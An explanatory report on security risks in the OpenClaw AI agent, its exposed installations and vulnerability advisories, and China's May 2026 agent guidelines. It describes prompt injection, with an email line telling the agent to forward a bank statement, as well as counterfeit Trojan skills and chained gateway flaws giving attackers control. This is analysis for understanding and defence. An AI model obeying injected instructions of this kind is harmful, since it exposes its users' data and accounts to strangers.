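# Open-source agent security risks and China's May 2026 guidelines on AI agents

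## What China issued in May 2026 and what Xinhua reported

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people run on their own machine or a rented server and operate through messaging apps. By March 2026 many people in China were using it, and Chinese security bodies were warning about it. On 8 May three government bodies issued national guidelines on AI agents. About a week later Xinhua, the state news agency, presented China's rule-making on agents as a response to rising vulnerabilities in open-source technologies, using OpenClaw as its example. The guidelines do not mention OpenClaw, so their connection to it is less clear than Xinhua suggested.

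### How an agent such as OpenClaw works

An agent can take actions itself, whereas a chatbot produces text and leaves the user to decide what to do with it. Suppose someone uses the messaging app Telegram to ask OpenClaw to move a dentist's appointment to next week. The message first reaches the gateway, the OpenClaw component that receives all connections, checks who is asking and passes instructions to the other parts. OpenClaw then sends the request and a description of the available tools to a language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models.

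The model can only write text, so it writes a request to open the calendar and list next week's free hours. OpenClaw does this and returns the result. The model then writes a request to search the mailbox for the clinic's address, and another to email the clinic proposing Tuesday at ten. Once the clinic agrees, the agent changes the calendar entry and reports back on Telegram. A chatbot would have drafted the email and left the rest to the user. Here, the user wrote one sentence and approved none of the steps in between.

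All this requires standing access to the calendar, the mailbox and whatever else the user wants the agent to handle. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly as saying that agents "need to read your files, access your credentials, execute commands". Credentials are the passwords and keys that open other services. How much personal data the agent can reach depends partly on where it runs. OpenClaw runs either on a local computer or, as *Agents Unleashed* explains, in a cloud virtual machine, which is a simulated computer on a provider's server. On a family laptop, the agent may be able to reach tax returns and photographs. A new virtual machine holds only what the user puts there, but the agent may still have the credentials for the user's email.

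Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published the software on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. He renamed it CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot in early January. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, then complained that the name infringed its trademark, and Steinberger changed it to Moltbot on 27 January 2026. Three days later he renamed it OpenClaw because he found Moltbot awkward to say. The MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the code, and Chinese companies have built their own products on it, including Tencent's QClaw and Moonshot's KimiClaw. On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would look after the project. The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August.

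AI agents existed before OpenClaw, both in China and elsewhere. The *Lexicon* from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, covers several earlier ones. They include Manus, which a Wuhan start-up developed with backing from Tencent, and AutoGLM-Rumination, an open-source system from the Beijing firm Zhipu AI.

### Skills, prompt injection and vulnerabilities

Users can extend OpenClaw with skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that teach an agent a task such as working with a particular calendar service. In OpenClaw, a skill is a folder containing a text file that the model reads. Anyone can write one, so a person who installs a stranger's skill lets that stranger instruct the agent.

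An agent can also receive instructions from someone other than its user. Prompt injection means placing such instructions in text the agent will read, so that it follows them as if they were the user's. In the dentist example, the clinic's reply might contain a line telling the assistant to forward the user's latest bank statement to another address. The model receives the user's request and the clinic's email in the same stream of text, and it may act on both. The attack can succeed even if OpenClaw's code works as intended.

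A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The usual remedy is a new version of the program. The software's project normally publishes a security advisory, which describes the vulnerability and its fix. Many vulnerabilities also receive a CVE, a numbered entry in the international catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities. China keeps its own catalogues, including the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD), which also publishes bulletins. Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) says that on 2 April 2026 the CNNVD reported a surge of AI-related vulnerabilities over ten days in late March.

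On 6 May 2026 the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security recorded a flaw in versions of OpenClaw before 2026.4.10, under the title *OpenClaw 安全漏洞* (2026) ("OpenClaw security vulnerability"). OpenClaw can run a browser inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach on the machine. The affected versions left the browser's control channel, through which other software can steer it, open to connections from outside the sandbox. The same flaw is numbered CVE-2026-43581 in the international catalogue and has further numbers in other databases. Anyone adding up entries therefore has to know which catalogue they come from, which matters for the figure Xinhua later cited.

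### The guidelines of 8 May

The full title is the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Three bodies issued the document jointly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and AI services. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the state's economic planner, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and the software industry. *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026), from the business news outlet Caixin, presents the document as a step in Beijing's plan to spread AI through key industries. That plan is the "AI Plus" action, which the State Council, China's cabinet, launched in August 2025. One of its targets is more than 70 per cent adoption of new-generation smart devices, agents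 and similar applications by 2027.

The three bodies define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", according to the full translation that accompanies Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The English in the bilingual text from Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, differs only slightly. OpenClaw fits this definition, as do many other systems. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) gives the examples of mobile phone assistants, "intelligent stewards" built into devices, and agents in the cloud. The guidelines also cover robots that clean, carry goods or help care for the elderly.

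The measures fall into four areas, and the translation numbers them from 1 to 38:

- **Foundations (four measures).** The state is to support research on models and agent software, write technical standards, and plan an "intelligent internet" in which agents have registered identities and can find one another.
- **Security (ten measures).** These cover what an agent may decide without its user, protection against attacks and faulty components, stricter supervision in sensitive sectors, and self-regulation by industry.
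- **Applications (nineteen measures).** Each describes a field in which the three bodies want to see agents at work, from laboratory research and farming to hospitals, courts and public tenders.
- **Ecosystem (five measures).** The government is to encourage open-source projects, industry alliances, software stores for agents, pilot schemes and sales abroad.

Half of the numbered measures are about using agents, and roughly a quarter are about security. Counting headings gives a fair idea of what the document covers, but it is a crude measure because one security clause could restrict companies more than a dozen clauses encouraging them to develop farming software.

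Much of the detail will have to come from standards. China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) works on these under the CAC's guidance. It has since published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), which includes an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

### Xinhua's two reports

Xinhua covered the guidelines twice within about a week, and the two reports are easy to confuse because both concern the same document.

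Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) appeared on 8 May and is a plain announcement. It gives the issuers, the definition and the four areas, and links the guidelines to the AI Plus action. It covers security in one short sentence. OpenClaw is mentioned only in the caption of a photograph taken in the city of Huzhou on 11 March, which shows a mobile phone running the software.

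That photograph has little significance. Xinhua had already used it on 23 March with a different story, *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, developers* (2026). The central government's website carried Xinhua's 8 May announcement without it, and the Qatari newspaper *The Peninsula* ran the same text with a picture of mobile robots in a factory. Other state media also left out OpenClaw. Yang (2026) described the guidelines as part of AI Plus in *China issues guidelines to regulate, promote AI agents*, which *China Daily* published on the day of their release. Ten days later, in *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents*, Tang (2026) reported the CAC's concern about privacy leaks, unauthorised operations and misbehaving agents, which the CAC attributed to the autonomy and broad permissions of agents in general.

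The later Xinhua report reads quite differently. The People's Government of Hunan Province reposted it on 17 May as *China Accelerates AI Agent Governance amid Emerging Security Risks* (2026), but Xinhua had published it a few days earlier, most likely on 14 May or just after midnight on 15 May, Beijing time. This estimate is based on ThreatCluster's *China Enhances AI Governance Amid OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (2026), a page on a security news aggregator, which has a first-seen time of 16:43 UTC on 14 May (00:43 on 15 May in Beijing).

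Xinhua's opening sentence said that China was stepping up efforts to regulate and secure agents "in response to an increase in vulnerabilities tied to emerging open-source technologies". It then presented the guidelines as the leading example of those efforts. Xinhua thus gave the vulnerabilities as the reason for the efforts as a whole and only implied that they were the reason for the guidelines. ThreatCluster's automatic summary stated explicitly that China had issued the guidelines in response to security risks.

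Some of the other rules in Xinhua's list have no obvious link to open-source flaws. In April, the CAC and four other departments issued regulations on AI services that imitate human company. The regulations require security assessments and propose an "AI sandbox" platform, which seems to mean a supervised setting for trying out services rather than the technical barrier described above. MIIT and other authorities had also released ethics review guidelines that require AI models to be robust, controllable, transparent and accountable.

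For the security problem itself, Xinhua drew on four kinds of evidence:

- **A count.** CNNVD recorded 111 vulnerabilities associated with OpenClaw between 14 and 28 April, ranging from access control errors to critical code issues. Xinhua did not say how many were serious, or how many already had a fix.
- **Earlier warnings.** MIIT and CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, had issued a series of them. CNCERT/CC publishes alerts about threats to Chinese networks; in one of 10 March, which Jiang (2026) covered in *Agency warns of security risks in AI tool OpenClaw due to vulnerabilities*, it called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile".
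- **Counterfeit skills.** The National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, which tracks malicious software, had found "a large number" of fake OpenClaw skill packages with Trojans inside. A Trojan is a harmful program that poses as a useful one. Xinhua gave no figure.
- **A list of threats.** The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), an international non-profit foundation, counts agent goal hijacking and tool misuse among the core threats to agents. In the former an attacker replaces the aim the agent is pursuing, for example by prompt injection; in the latter the agent turns tools it may legitimately use to a harmful end.

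These are different kinds of problem. A new version of OpenClaw can fix an access control error, but it cannot by itself remove a counterfeit skill that a user has already installed. The OWASP list covers agents whether or not they are open-source, so it is better evidence that agents are risky than that open-source software is the cause.

The rest of the report consists of comments from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Tian Suning, co-founder of the cybersecurity firm AsiaInfo, predicted that OpenClaw-type agents would probably become the next generation of operating systems, and said that the ownership and security of data and agents had become critical issues. AsiaInfo's security arm has released an Agent Trust Framework for companies concerned about these issues. Liang Hongwei of Alibaba Cloud, which sells cloud services, warned against letting employees run unregulated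 OpenClaw at work and recommended deployment in the cloud. On 20 May, less than a week after the report, Alibaba released its own agent product, MuleRun, which the Council on Foreign Relations described in *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* as the company's answer to the OpenClaw craze.

Liu Longwei of Tuya Smart, which sells an AI cloud platform, spoke partly as a user of OpenClaw. Tuya has given all its staff "digital employees" built on modified versions of the software. Liu acknowledged that this brought extra security pressure, which the company addresses with six layers of defence. His comment is the most informative of the three because Tuya knows the risks and has still deployed OpenClaw to its entire workforce. Liang's warning may also be sound, but Xinhua quoted no independent researcher who could have confirmed it.

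## How OpenClaw spread in China and how it was installed

People can download OpenClaw without registering, so nobody has a list of its users. Internet scans, web traffic, company announcements and reporters' firsthand accounts of people queuing for help installing it show that OpenClaw was widely used in China by March 2026, but they don't provide a reliable number of users.

### What the adoption figures count

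SecurityScorecard, an American cybersecurity firm, counted 85,000 running copies of OpenClaw in China in mid-March and 48,900 in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations cites these figures without explaining how the firm got them. SecurityScorecard's other OpenClaw counts come from scanning the internet. If these do too, they leave out copies that outsiders cannot reach, which probably include most of those on home computers. One person can also run several copies, so the number of users could be higher or lower than the number of copies counted.

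On 13 March a centre under China's Ministry of Public Security published a much lower figure of about 23,000 active "internet assets" in China, out of more than 200,000 worldwide, according to *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw* (Zhao, 2026). Zhao does not define an asset or describe the counting method. The two counts for China date from about the same time but differ almost fourfold, so neither is a safe basis for a precise claim.

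Web traffic and GitHub stars measure interest in OpenClaw. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a classification of agent platforms with OpenClaw as its main case, cites a 1,436 per cent monthly rise in traffic from Chinese internet addresses. That figure comes from statistics pages that draw on Similarweb, which estimates website visits, and many visitors to a project's website never run its software. OpenClaw's code is hosted on GitHub, where any account holder can bookmark a project with one click by giving it a star. OpenClaw had 250,829 stars on 3 March and about 335,000 on 24 March. *ASTELD* links that growth to the craze in China, but people can star a project without installing it.

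In its 10 March alert, CNCERT/CC said downloads were surging and the major domestic cloud platforms all offered one-click deployment, China Daily (2026) reported. One Beijing programmer's side job installing OpenClaw for others grew within weeks to more than 100 employees and 7,000 orders, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) describes many people losing interest in less than a month because running an agent locally took too much time, skill and money. ("Lobster" is OpenClaw's Chinese nickname, after its logo.) An abandoned copy can still be a risk if it keeps running with its owner's passwords.

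### Why it spread so quickly

OpenClaw cost little to run in China. An agent calls its language model many times during one task, and uses it five to thirty times as much as a chat conversation does, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Chinese models can cost between a fifth and a twentieth as much as American ones, and OpenClaw works with either. *Lobster buffet* (2026), a CNBC report of 12 March, cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many models. The three suppliers that OpenClaw users on OpenRouter used most in the previous month were all Chinese. OpenRouter has customers in many countries, so this shows the appeal of Chinese models rather than the number of Chinese users.

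Chinese companies also connected the agent to apps their customers already had. OpenClaw originally worked through WhatsApp and Telegram, both of which China blocks. Tencent now offers QClaw for personal use and WorkBuddy for the workplace, and people can control both through WeChat. ByteDance added OpenClaw features to its office app Feishu, and its cloud unit launched ArkClaw, which opens in a browser and needs no local set-up. Alibaba's JVS Claw is a phone app for people who cannot program. Zhipu AI's AutoClaw installs with one click and comes with more than 50 skills. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports tests of several of these products and also covers Moonshot's KimiClaw and MiniMax's MaxClaw.

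Five large cloud providers launched one-click deployment of OpenClaw within weeks of it becoming popular. China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw's China frenzy* (2026) argues that they did so to lock in customers and sell computing power. These companies sell the servers and model calls that an agent needs to run all day.

They also helped people install OpenClaw. Fortune (2026) reported that almost 1,000 people queued at Tencent's Shenzhen head office one Friday in March, where the company's engineers set up the agent for students, retirees and office workers. Baidu held similar events in Beijing. Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026) describes Fan Xinquan, a 60-year-old retired electronics worker who hoped the agent would organise his knowledge of the industry. The online retailer JD.com sold remote installation by Lenovo's support team for 399 yuan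 (about $58).

Local governments also offered money, mainly to people building businesses with the software. According to *Lobster buffet*, Shenzhen's Longgang district and Hefei's high-tech zone each proposed equity financing of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.46 million), given in exchange for a share of the company. Both also proposed direct subsidies for "one-person companies" using OpenClaw. These are businesses that one person or a few people build quickly with AI. A district of Suzhou proposed similar subsidies, with 30 days of free office space, accommodation and meals.

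TechRadar's *Why is OpenClaw so popular in China?* concludes that institutions coordinated a meaningful part of the adoption. That is a fair description of the companies' role. The local proposals in *Lobster buffet* date from the week before 12 March, when interest was already high, so they may have prolonged the craze but probably did not start it.

### Where people run it

Fortune describes Tencent's engineers installing OpenClaw on laptops, while *Lobster buffet* describes them installing it on Tencent's cloud servers. Where OpenClaw is installed largely determines what an intruder, or the agent itself, can damage.

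OpenClaw normally acts with all the rights of the user's account when it runs on their everyday computer. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which examined the code as of February, found that the default agent can run programs on the machine and that its main session runs outside a sandbox unless the user sets one up. On a work laptop, the agent can therefore open any shared drive and use any saved login that the employee can.

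VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported a case from Britain in which someone offered access to a chief executive's computer for $25,000. The offer appeared on 22 February on BreachForums, a forum for stolen data. The main selling point was the executive's OpenClaw assistant, which stored its information in unencrypted text files. The seller promised the assistant's conversations, the company's production database, and keys to messaging and share-trading accounts. VentureBeat does not explain how the seller got in.

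Some people bought a separate computer for their agents. The shopping site Tmall reported that computer sales rose 40 per cent in March, which the Council on Foreign Relations attributes to these buyers. A separate computer keeps the agent away from personal files, but the agent can still access any account it has to log in to.

A rented cloud server offers the same separation and is easy to wipe. But it usually has a public internet address, so a mistake in its settings can expose the agent immediately. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, a scan from 3 February by the security company Hunt.io, found that 98.6 per cent of the deployments it identified were on cloud or hosting services. That share is high partly because home routers hide most local copies from such scans. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) found that thousands of the machines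 running OpenClaw also ran database services.

Caixin Global (2026) reports that Chinese companies often isolate OpenClaw in the cloud for security. If a vendor manages the service, customers do not have to configure a server, and the vendor can install updates and block outsiders from the gateway. But customers entrust the vendor with their credentials, and one mistake by the vendor could affect all of them. Isolation also does not stop prompt injection, because the agent still reads its user's email.

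Paid installers also create a security risk. A Chinese university warns in a security notice on OpenClaw that a stranger with access to the computer could install malware or copy the owner's API keys, the codes that let software use paid online services.

### How an installation becomes reachable from the internet

The gateway waits for connections on port 18789. A port is a number that tells a computer which program should receive an incoming connection. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the gateway by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Censys operates a search engine for internet-connected devices. An installation usually becomes open to strangers in several steps:

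1. **The user changes the listening address.** The default is 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself. Someone who wants to open the control panel from elsewhere changes it to 0.0.0.0, which makes the gateway listen on all the machine's network connections. BestHub's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* adds that Chinese tutorials and one-click scripts often leave out the protective settings.
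2. **The network lets outsiders through.** A home router normally turns away unexpected connections, but its owner can tell it to forward them to the computer. On a rented server, an overly broad firewall rule has the same effect. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* lists both among the causes of exposure.
3. **The gateway fails to check the visitor.** Some users set no access token, which serves as a password, or choose one as simple as "a". Early versions also trusted any request from 127.0.0.1, as *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) explains. Many servers run a second program, a reverse proxy, that receives visitors' requests and passes them on. If it runs on the same machine, a stranger's request can appear to come from the owner.

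Huanqiu's *极易成为网络攻击重点目标 “养龙虾”要警惕这五类安全风险* reproduces a notice in which the Ministry of Public Security's centre instead gives 0.0.0.0 as the default address and says that remote access needs no account. The university notice attributes that default to older versions, which may explain the disagreement. Under the older default, a user could skip the first step and still end up with an exposed gateway.

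Censys notes that the project recommends remote access through an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that lets the owner reach the gateway without opening it to anyone else. Even a gateway that accepts only local connections is not completely safe, because one early flaw let a malicious web page attack it through the user's browser.

A stranger who gets past the gateway can order the agent to read files, run commands and spend the owner's credit with a model company. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* points out that the intruder inherits whatever access the agent has, and the resulting activity can look legitimate. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, documented a limited case from 25 January, in which a researcher found hundreds of open control panels and was able to reach stored credentials.

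### How many installations were exposed

To count exposed installations, a scanner contacts public internet addresses and checks whether the replies look like OpenClaw's. Organisations differ in what they accept as a match. In January, Censys searched for the titles of control panels under OpenClaw's two previous names. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports that the security firm Bitsight added up what it saw over nearly two weeks. SecurityScorecard kept a live dashboard, and TechRadar's *'The math is simple'* gives an early total from SecurityScorecard's study. fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* summarises a public list called the Exposure Watchboard.

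| Date (2026) | Counter | What was counted | Worldwide | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Control panels, by page title | 21,639 | Second to the US |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight, in Cruz | Instances seen over the period | Over 30,000 | Not given |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard, in TechRadar | Instances, at 28,663 addresses | 40,214 | Not given |
| 13 March | Ministry of Public Security centre, in Zhao | "Internet assets", method not given | Over 200,000 | About 23,000 |
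| 24 March | Etay Maor of Cato Networks, in VentureBeat | Live Censys search, query not given | "Almost half a million" | Not given |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Censys search on four ports | 63,070 | About half on Chinese companies' clouds |
| Undated | Watchboard, in fanweixiao | Entries on a public list | 605,904 | 345,097 |

The totals differ partly because some count instances and others count internet addresses, which several instances can share. SecurityScorecard's dashboard also refreshed every 15 minutes, and its count passed 135,000 in February, as The Register reported in *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. The Chinese cloud companies in CyberDesserts' count rent out servers abroad as well, so some of the machines on their clouds, which made up half the total, may have been outside China.

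The figure of 500,000 is much weaker. Li and colleagues repeated it in August as "500,000+", citing VentureBeat and SecurityScorecard. But it comes from a single search that Maor, a security executive, ran during an interview with VentureBeat. He said the total had been 230,000 a week earlier. One week after the interview, CyberDesserts searched the same company's data with a published query and found 63,070 machines that had responded to recent scans. A fall of almost 90 per cent in a week is hard to believe, so the two searches probably matched different things. CyberDesserts' figure is better because others can repeat the search, although it misses gateways on unusual ports.

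Li and colleagues also cite the 500,000 figure alongside "15,000+" installations that attackers could take over. The smaller figure matches SecurityScorecard's February finding of about 15,200 vulnerable addresses out of 42,900, which Penligent, a security company, traces to the original study. That is 35 per cent of the addresses in SecurityScorecard's data, but comparing the same 15,200 with 500,000 makes the share look like 3 per cent.

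The Watchboard's even larger total also has problems. When the board listed 250,586 instances, BestHub put China's share at about 14,000 and called it the largest of any country. The version that fanweixiao summarises lists 345,097 in China, and the page promotes a commercial security product. Neither article explains whether the board removes installations that have gone offline.

The trend in exposure is also uncertain. CyberDesserts infers a 53 per cent fall since February by comparing its count of 63,070 with SecurityScorecard's 135,000, but the two figures come from different scanners, and Censys' own January count was only 21,639.

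### Reachable, vulnerable and attacked

A scan that finds a gateway shows only that it responds to connections. Censys found that most of the control panels it could reach in January required a token for access. Someone without the token would need to guess it, steal it or exploit a flaw in the software to get in.

Estimates of how many installations had such a flaw vary with the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports SecurityScorecard's finding that 63 per cent of deployments were vulnerable in some way, and that attackers could run their own commands on 12,812 of them. According to the IT security company Conscia, the independent researcher Maor Dayan found 42,665 exposed instances and actively verified that 5,194 of them, about 12 per cent, were vulnerable. Dayan's figure is probably a minimum, since an installation could still be vulnerable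 if its test failed or was never run.

There is less evidence of actual attacks. On 31 March GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning across the internet, saw 9,993 addresses probing port 18789 and classified 3,282 of them as malicious. Other software also uses that port, so some of the probes may have been unrelated to OpenClaw. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks, described a decoy server that recorded only 52 requests mentioning OpenClaw or other AI products between 10 March and 13 April. Those requests show that people were searching for targets, but not that anyone broke in.

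SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breaches, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026), but this does not establish that attackers got in through OpenClaw. BestHub describes an experiment in which intruders compromised a deliberately exposed installation within minutes, which suggests that an unprotected gateway is in real danger. However, none of these sources gives the number of ordinary users' installations that attackers took over.

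## The software vulnerabilities recorded in OpenClaw

An intruder who finds an OpenClaw gateway on the internet usually still needs a stolen token or a software flaw to get further. OpenClaw has had many flaws, and by 30 April 2026 the project had published 535 security advisories, according to its blog post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*. Xinhua's figure of 111 vulnerabilities in two weeks comes from a different catalogue and counts something else. Both figures are hard to interpret without some idea of what the software is supposed to check.

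### What each part has to check

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, trace how a message travels through the program. All three work at Texas A&M University. Suppose a user asks OpenClaw over Telegram to shrink a folder of photographs, a job that means running a command on the computer. The request passes through six stages:

1. **Messaging channel.** OpenClaw has a separate piece of code, called an adapter, for each of the 15 messaging platforms it supports. The Telegram adapter has to establish that the message really came from Telegram and that the sender is on the owner's allowlist, the list of people who may give the agent orders.
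2. **Gateway.** The gateway checks the access token of whatever is connecting to it. It also has to confirm that the holder of that token may make this particular kind of request.
3. **Agent runtime.** This part assembles the text for the language model from the new message, the earlier conversation and the instructions in any installed skills. It has to keep the user's orders apart from text the agent has merely read.
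4. **Tool dispatch.** The model replies with a request to use a tool, and this part turns the request into an operation. For a file, it has to check that the location is one the agent may use. A command goes back through the gateway to the computer that will run it.
5. **Command check.** Before anything runs, OpenClaw compares the command with a list of permitted ones and looks up whether the owner has approved it.
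6. **Execution.** The command runs either directly on the machine, with the user's full rights, or in a sandbox. OpenClaw builds its sandboxes with Docker, a program that creates isolated environments called containers, and it has to make sure that the container cannot reach the rest of the machine.

No barrier separates these parts of OpenClaw. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, a source-code study from the University at Buffalo, that each part runs with all the agent's rights. They describe most of the faults as ordinary kinds of software mistakes that programmers have known about for years. A missing check that might crash a photo editor can, in OpenClaw, give a stranger access to the command line and the user's stored passwords.

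### Where the 470 advisories fall

The Texas A&M study covers 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026, which came in three waves. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while the project was still merging fixes for the first group. The other 247 came between 1 March and 15 April. The daily rate rose from about four to more than twelve, then fell to about five.

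| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% | Accepting a request without checking the caller's rights |
| Messaging channels | 119 | 25.3% | Recognising senders by names they can change |
| Command check | 77 | 16.4% | Misreading what a command will do |
| Tool dispatch | 69 | 14.7% | Letting a tool reach files or addresses outside its limits |
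| Container | 39 | 8.3% | Accepting settings that weaken the sandbox |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% | Loading other people's content without verifying it |
| Context window (the text the model reads) | 11 | 2.3% | Placing outside text among trusted instructions |
| Other parts | 6 | 1.3% | Various |

The gateway has the most advisories and the most serious ones. Seven are critical and 47 are high, together 45 per cent of its total. Every other part relies on the gateway to decide who may do what, so someone who gets control of it can reach all of them. The container has far fewer advisories, but 16 of its 39 are high or critical.

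These shares partly reflect where people were looking. In a February snapshot of 190 advisories, the command check had the most, with 46. By April it had 77 but ranked third, because researchers had found even more flaws in the gateway and the channels. Advisories for the channels rose from 35 to 119 in the same period.

The small number of advisories about the context window is a poor measure of the danger there, because prompt injections that don't exploit a flaw in the code aren't recorded in advisories.

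Suwansathit and colleagues trace most of the problems to OpenClaw's design, which has no common rule for whom and what to trust and instead handles each trust decision separately. Programmers working on different parts can therefore make the same mistake independently, and fixing it in one place doesn't fix it elsewhere. Flaws that look moderate on their own can also combine. The study describes three advisories for flaws in the gateway and the component that runs commands. Together, these flaws allowed an attacker to go from a model's tool request to full control of the machine.

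### The main kinds of flaw

The clearest example of a repeated error in OpenClaw is identifying senders by names that other people could take. The chat service Nextcloud Talk gives every user a permanent account identifier and a display name that the user can change at any time. OpenClaw's adapter accepted either one when it checked whether a sender was on the allowlist, so anyone who took the name of a permitted person could give the agent orders. The Telegram adapter had a similar weakness with usernames, which people can give up and strangers can then claim.

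Thirteen advisories in the February snapshot describe this error, on platforms including Discord, Google Chat, Feishu and iMessage. In the Telegram case, one of the project's automatic tests confirmed that OpenClaw accepted senders by username, and after the fix the same test confirms that it refuses them. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared identity check would have prevented all thirteen. That seems right, since both fixes they examine in detail mainly deleted the code that matched names.

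Ten more channel advisories in the snapshot concern messages that OpenClaw accepted without verifying that they came from the platform. In one, the adapter for the telephone service Twilio had an option to skip this check, and its documentation described the option as "less secure".

The command check failed for a different reason. It relied on a command's text, which does not always show what the computer will run. Some programs contain many smaller programs, so approving one harmless use could approve much more. Other commands accept shortened forms of their options, and a ban on the full form did not block the short one. The project fixed three such flaws as separate bugs between 22 and 24 February, although all three came from relying on the text.

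File-handling flaws often involve checking a file's location too early. For example, OpenClaw might confirm that a file was inside a permitted folder and then follow a shortcut that led outside it.

OpenClaw's sandbox had hardly any protection of its own. OpenClaw passed the sandbox's settings straight to Docker, including settings that would have given the sandboxed agent control over Docker and, through it, the whole machine. The agent stayed isolated only as long as nobody changed Docker's safe defaults. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six, so it mostly created protection that had not existed before.

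### Testing whether the mistakes repeat

In the Buffalo study, Zhang and colleagues separately tested how alike these flaws are. They collected 446 advisories that they could trace to OpenClaw's source code and divided them by date. They used the 229 older ones to write search rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two tools that examine code without running it. Semgrep looks for patterns in the text of a program, and CodeQL can also follow data through it. The researchers then tried the rules on the 217 later advisories.

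Semgrep found 21.7 per cent of the later flaws with its existing rules and 66.8 per cent with the new ones, which were based on older OpenClaw flaws. CodeQL's detection rate rose from 13.8 to 75.1 per cent. These results support the Texas A&M diagnosis that the project's developers kept making the same kinds of mistake.

However, the high detection rates are partly due to broad rules, which flag many harmless lines of code along with many real flaws. A preliminary trial on OpenClaw's current code showed that people would have to sort through many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues say the method needs better filtering before developers can use it routinely.

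OpenClaw's developers made the opposite choice and wrote narrow rules, because people learn to ignore warnings when a rule raises too many false alarms. The project's *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading*, a post from before version 2.0, describes 148 of these rules, each based on an advisory, a report or a finding from a code review. The project runs them on every proposed change to stop old mistakes from returning. However, narrow rules are likely to miss more of the variants that the Buffalo rules are designed to find.

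### How one flaw worked: CVE-2026-25253

In the best-known early flaw, a single missing check could expose a whole installation. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an entry in the American government's National Vulnerability Database, describes how versions before 2026.1.29 took a gateway's address from a web link, connected to it without asking the user, and sent it a token.

Users control OpenClaw through a panel in their browser, which needs the address of a gateway to connect to. The affected versions accepted a gateway address from the extra information that a web link can carry after the page's address. The panel then logged in to that gateway as if it belonged to the user. If the gateway belonged to someone else, that person received the login token.

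According to GitLab's advisory database, which covers flaws in open-source packages, an attacker with the token could connect to the victim's gateway, loosen its sandbox and tool settings, and then run commands on the machine. The victim only had to click a link or visit a malicious site. Keeping the gateway off the internet did not prevent the attack, because the victim's browser made the outgoing connection.

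INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the vulnerability's severity as 8.8 out of 10, or "high", in *CVE-2026-25253* (2026). The American record classifies the error as an incorrect transfer of a resource between spheres, meaning that the private token reached a place where it did not belong.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the vulnerability's entry in the international catalogue, shows that MITRE reserved the number and published the record on the same evening, 1 February, when a fixed version was already available. The entry lists the affected package under its old name, clawdbot, so a company that searched its computers only for "openclaw" could have missed it.

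The Texas A&M study describes almost the same mistake in two other parts of the program, the code for outgoing messages and the agent's own tools. Both accepted any gateway address and sent the token there. The project fixed those separately. Someone who stole a token this way could also change the list of approved commands, because OpenClaw let anyone with permission to run commands also set the rules for them.

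### What CNNVD's 111 records measure

The 111 records in Xinhua's report cover the 15 days from 14 to 28 April, or about 7.4 a day. The Texas A&M study's 470 advisories cover 75 days, or about 6.3 a day. On this comparison, the daily rate in late April was only slightly higher than in the preceding months, and lower than in late February.

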